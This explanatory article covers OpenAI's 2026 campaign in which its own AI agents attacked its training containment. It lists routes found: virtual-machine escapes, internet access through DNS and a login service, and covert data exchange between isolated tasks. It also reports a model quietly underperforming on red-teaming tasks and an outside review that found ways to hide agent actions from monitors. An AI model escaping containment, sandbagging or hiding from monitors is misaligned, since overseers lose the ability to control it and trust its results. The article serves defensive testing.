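A passing result applies only to the equipment as it was when tested. Swapping one fibre module can change the speed or direction of a link, and a software update can change how the scanning computer treats a bad signature. Repeating every test after each small repair would stop most work, so an operator could retest only the parts that a change could affect and run the whole test once or twice a year. Someone may misjudge what a change affects, so the few devices at the boundary are worth retesting in full each time.

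### OpenAI's attack on its own containment

An acceptance test checks paths that the testers already know about. To look for others, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents attack its research environment in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports the results. Most of the defences were software, since OpenAI's offline training policy appears to rely on configured separation.

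The agents ran on some of OpenAI's most capable models, including a forthcoming version of GPT-6 Astra specialised in cybersecurity. They worked in parallel and cooperated towards three goals: reaching the live internet, crossing an internal security boundary, and communicating between isolated environments. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI ran the tests on separate copies of its infrastructure and gave the agents source code, configuration details and notes on possible weaknesses. The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens in total. Even 200 billion tokens would fill about 300 million pages.

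Some tests started as if the inner defences had already failed. The agent began outside its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of the host (the physical machine running the sandbox), and tried to reach the internet. This is a good way to test layered defences, because an outer layer goes untested if the inner layer stops every attack first.

The agents found several kinds of weakness:

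- **Virtual-machine escapes.** By combining flaws, agents got out of the lightweight virtual machines that confined them and ran code on the host.
- **Routes to the internet.** Agents found flaws in almost every service that still had limited internet access. In one case an agent used a connection that the firewall allowed to reach a restricted login service, and got that service to fetch an outside address.
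- **Supporting services.** Systems for login, logging and monitoring had weaknesses of their own.
- **Communication between isolated tasks.** Agents exchanged data through shared processors, and also through shared storage and a shared store of security certificates.

DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) notes that OpenAI had told the agents to look for these flaws. Even so, its models broke out of the small virtual machines it had introduced after the July attack. The company has since worked with the maintainers of three open-source isolation tools, Kata Containers, gVisor and Moby, to fix the flaws. It also tightened its network rules so that DNS queries, the route the model used on 20 September, can reach only approved domains. Two independent layers enforce this restriction.

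The internet findings support removing connections rather than guarding them. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says its environment isn't completely separate from outside networks, because running and monitoring experiments requires some connections. The agents found flaws in those connections.

OpenAI's main reassuring result, in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, is that the agents found no route to the internet that was both easy to exploit and hidden from its monitors. Diario TI reports that some of the flaws let agents reach the internet through internal services. If monitoring took 15 minutes to raise an alarm, as it did in September, an agent using a visible route would still have time to send out a password or attack another company.

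The result deserves some weight because the agents had more information than most attackers would have, and they reportedly found fewer flaws as the campaign went on. The falling rate could mean that few flaws remain or that the agents ran out of ideas. OpenAI itself expects future models to find flaws that are unknown today.

Testers can estimate what remains by comparing two teams that work separately. If the first finds $n_1$ flaws, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ of them are the same, the estimated total is

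$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one team found 20 flaws and the other 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total would be 30. The teams would have found 25 between them, leaving about 5. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the teams think independently. Copies of the same model probably don't, so they would tend to find the same flaws. That raises the overlap, $m$, and makes the estimate of remaining flaws too low. Using teams of people, or models from another developer, would give a more accurate estimate.

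A less expected problem emerged on 5 November. According to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that its monitors mostly missed this. There is no public evidence that this happened in the containment campaign, but the campaign used a model from the same family. If the model may not have tried, a search that finds no flaws is much weaker evidence that none exist. This doesn't cast doubt on the flaws that agents did report, because engineers could confirm and fix them. One partial check is to plant known flaws in the copied environment and count how many the agents report, although a model that recognised the planted flaws could report those and withhold others.

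These tests now help to decide whether training goes ahead. OpenAI has made large-scale red-teaming part of its safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to proceed. It has also reserved computing power to run the red-teaming continuously. In August, OpenAI had made security and containment one of four parts of its plan to prevent another incident like the July attack. The October announcement goes further by tying the tests to a decision, but it doesn't specify what finding would be serious enough to stop a training run.

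No outside group has published a replication of the campaign, but outsiders have confirmed parts of it. The flaws in public software appear in public records, and Imperva reproduced the one in Brotli. These confirmations don't support the claim about what the agents failed to find.

The review by METR and Redwood is the closest thing to an independent check, but it covered monitoring rather than containment and ended on 11 August, before the campaign. The researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that only 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. These findings matter for the October result, in which a route counts as closed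 if the monitors would notice someone using it.

OpenAI was expanding its monitoring during the review and says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a summary. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what it removed.

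A real replication looks feasible because OpenAI has already built isolated copies of its infrastructure for this purpose. An outside team could attack one of those copies on site, using models and human experts it chose, without touching a live training run. OpenAI would have to show that team source code and configuration details it would rather keep from competitors, and the team would need to be free to publish whether it got out.
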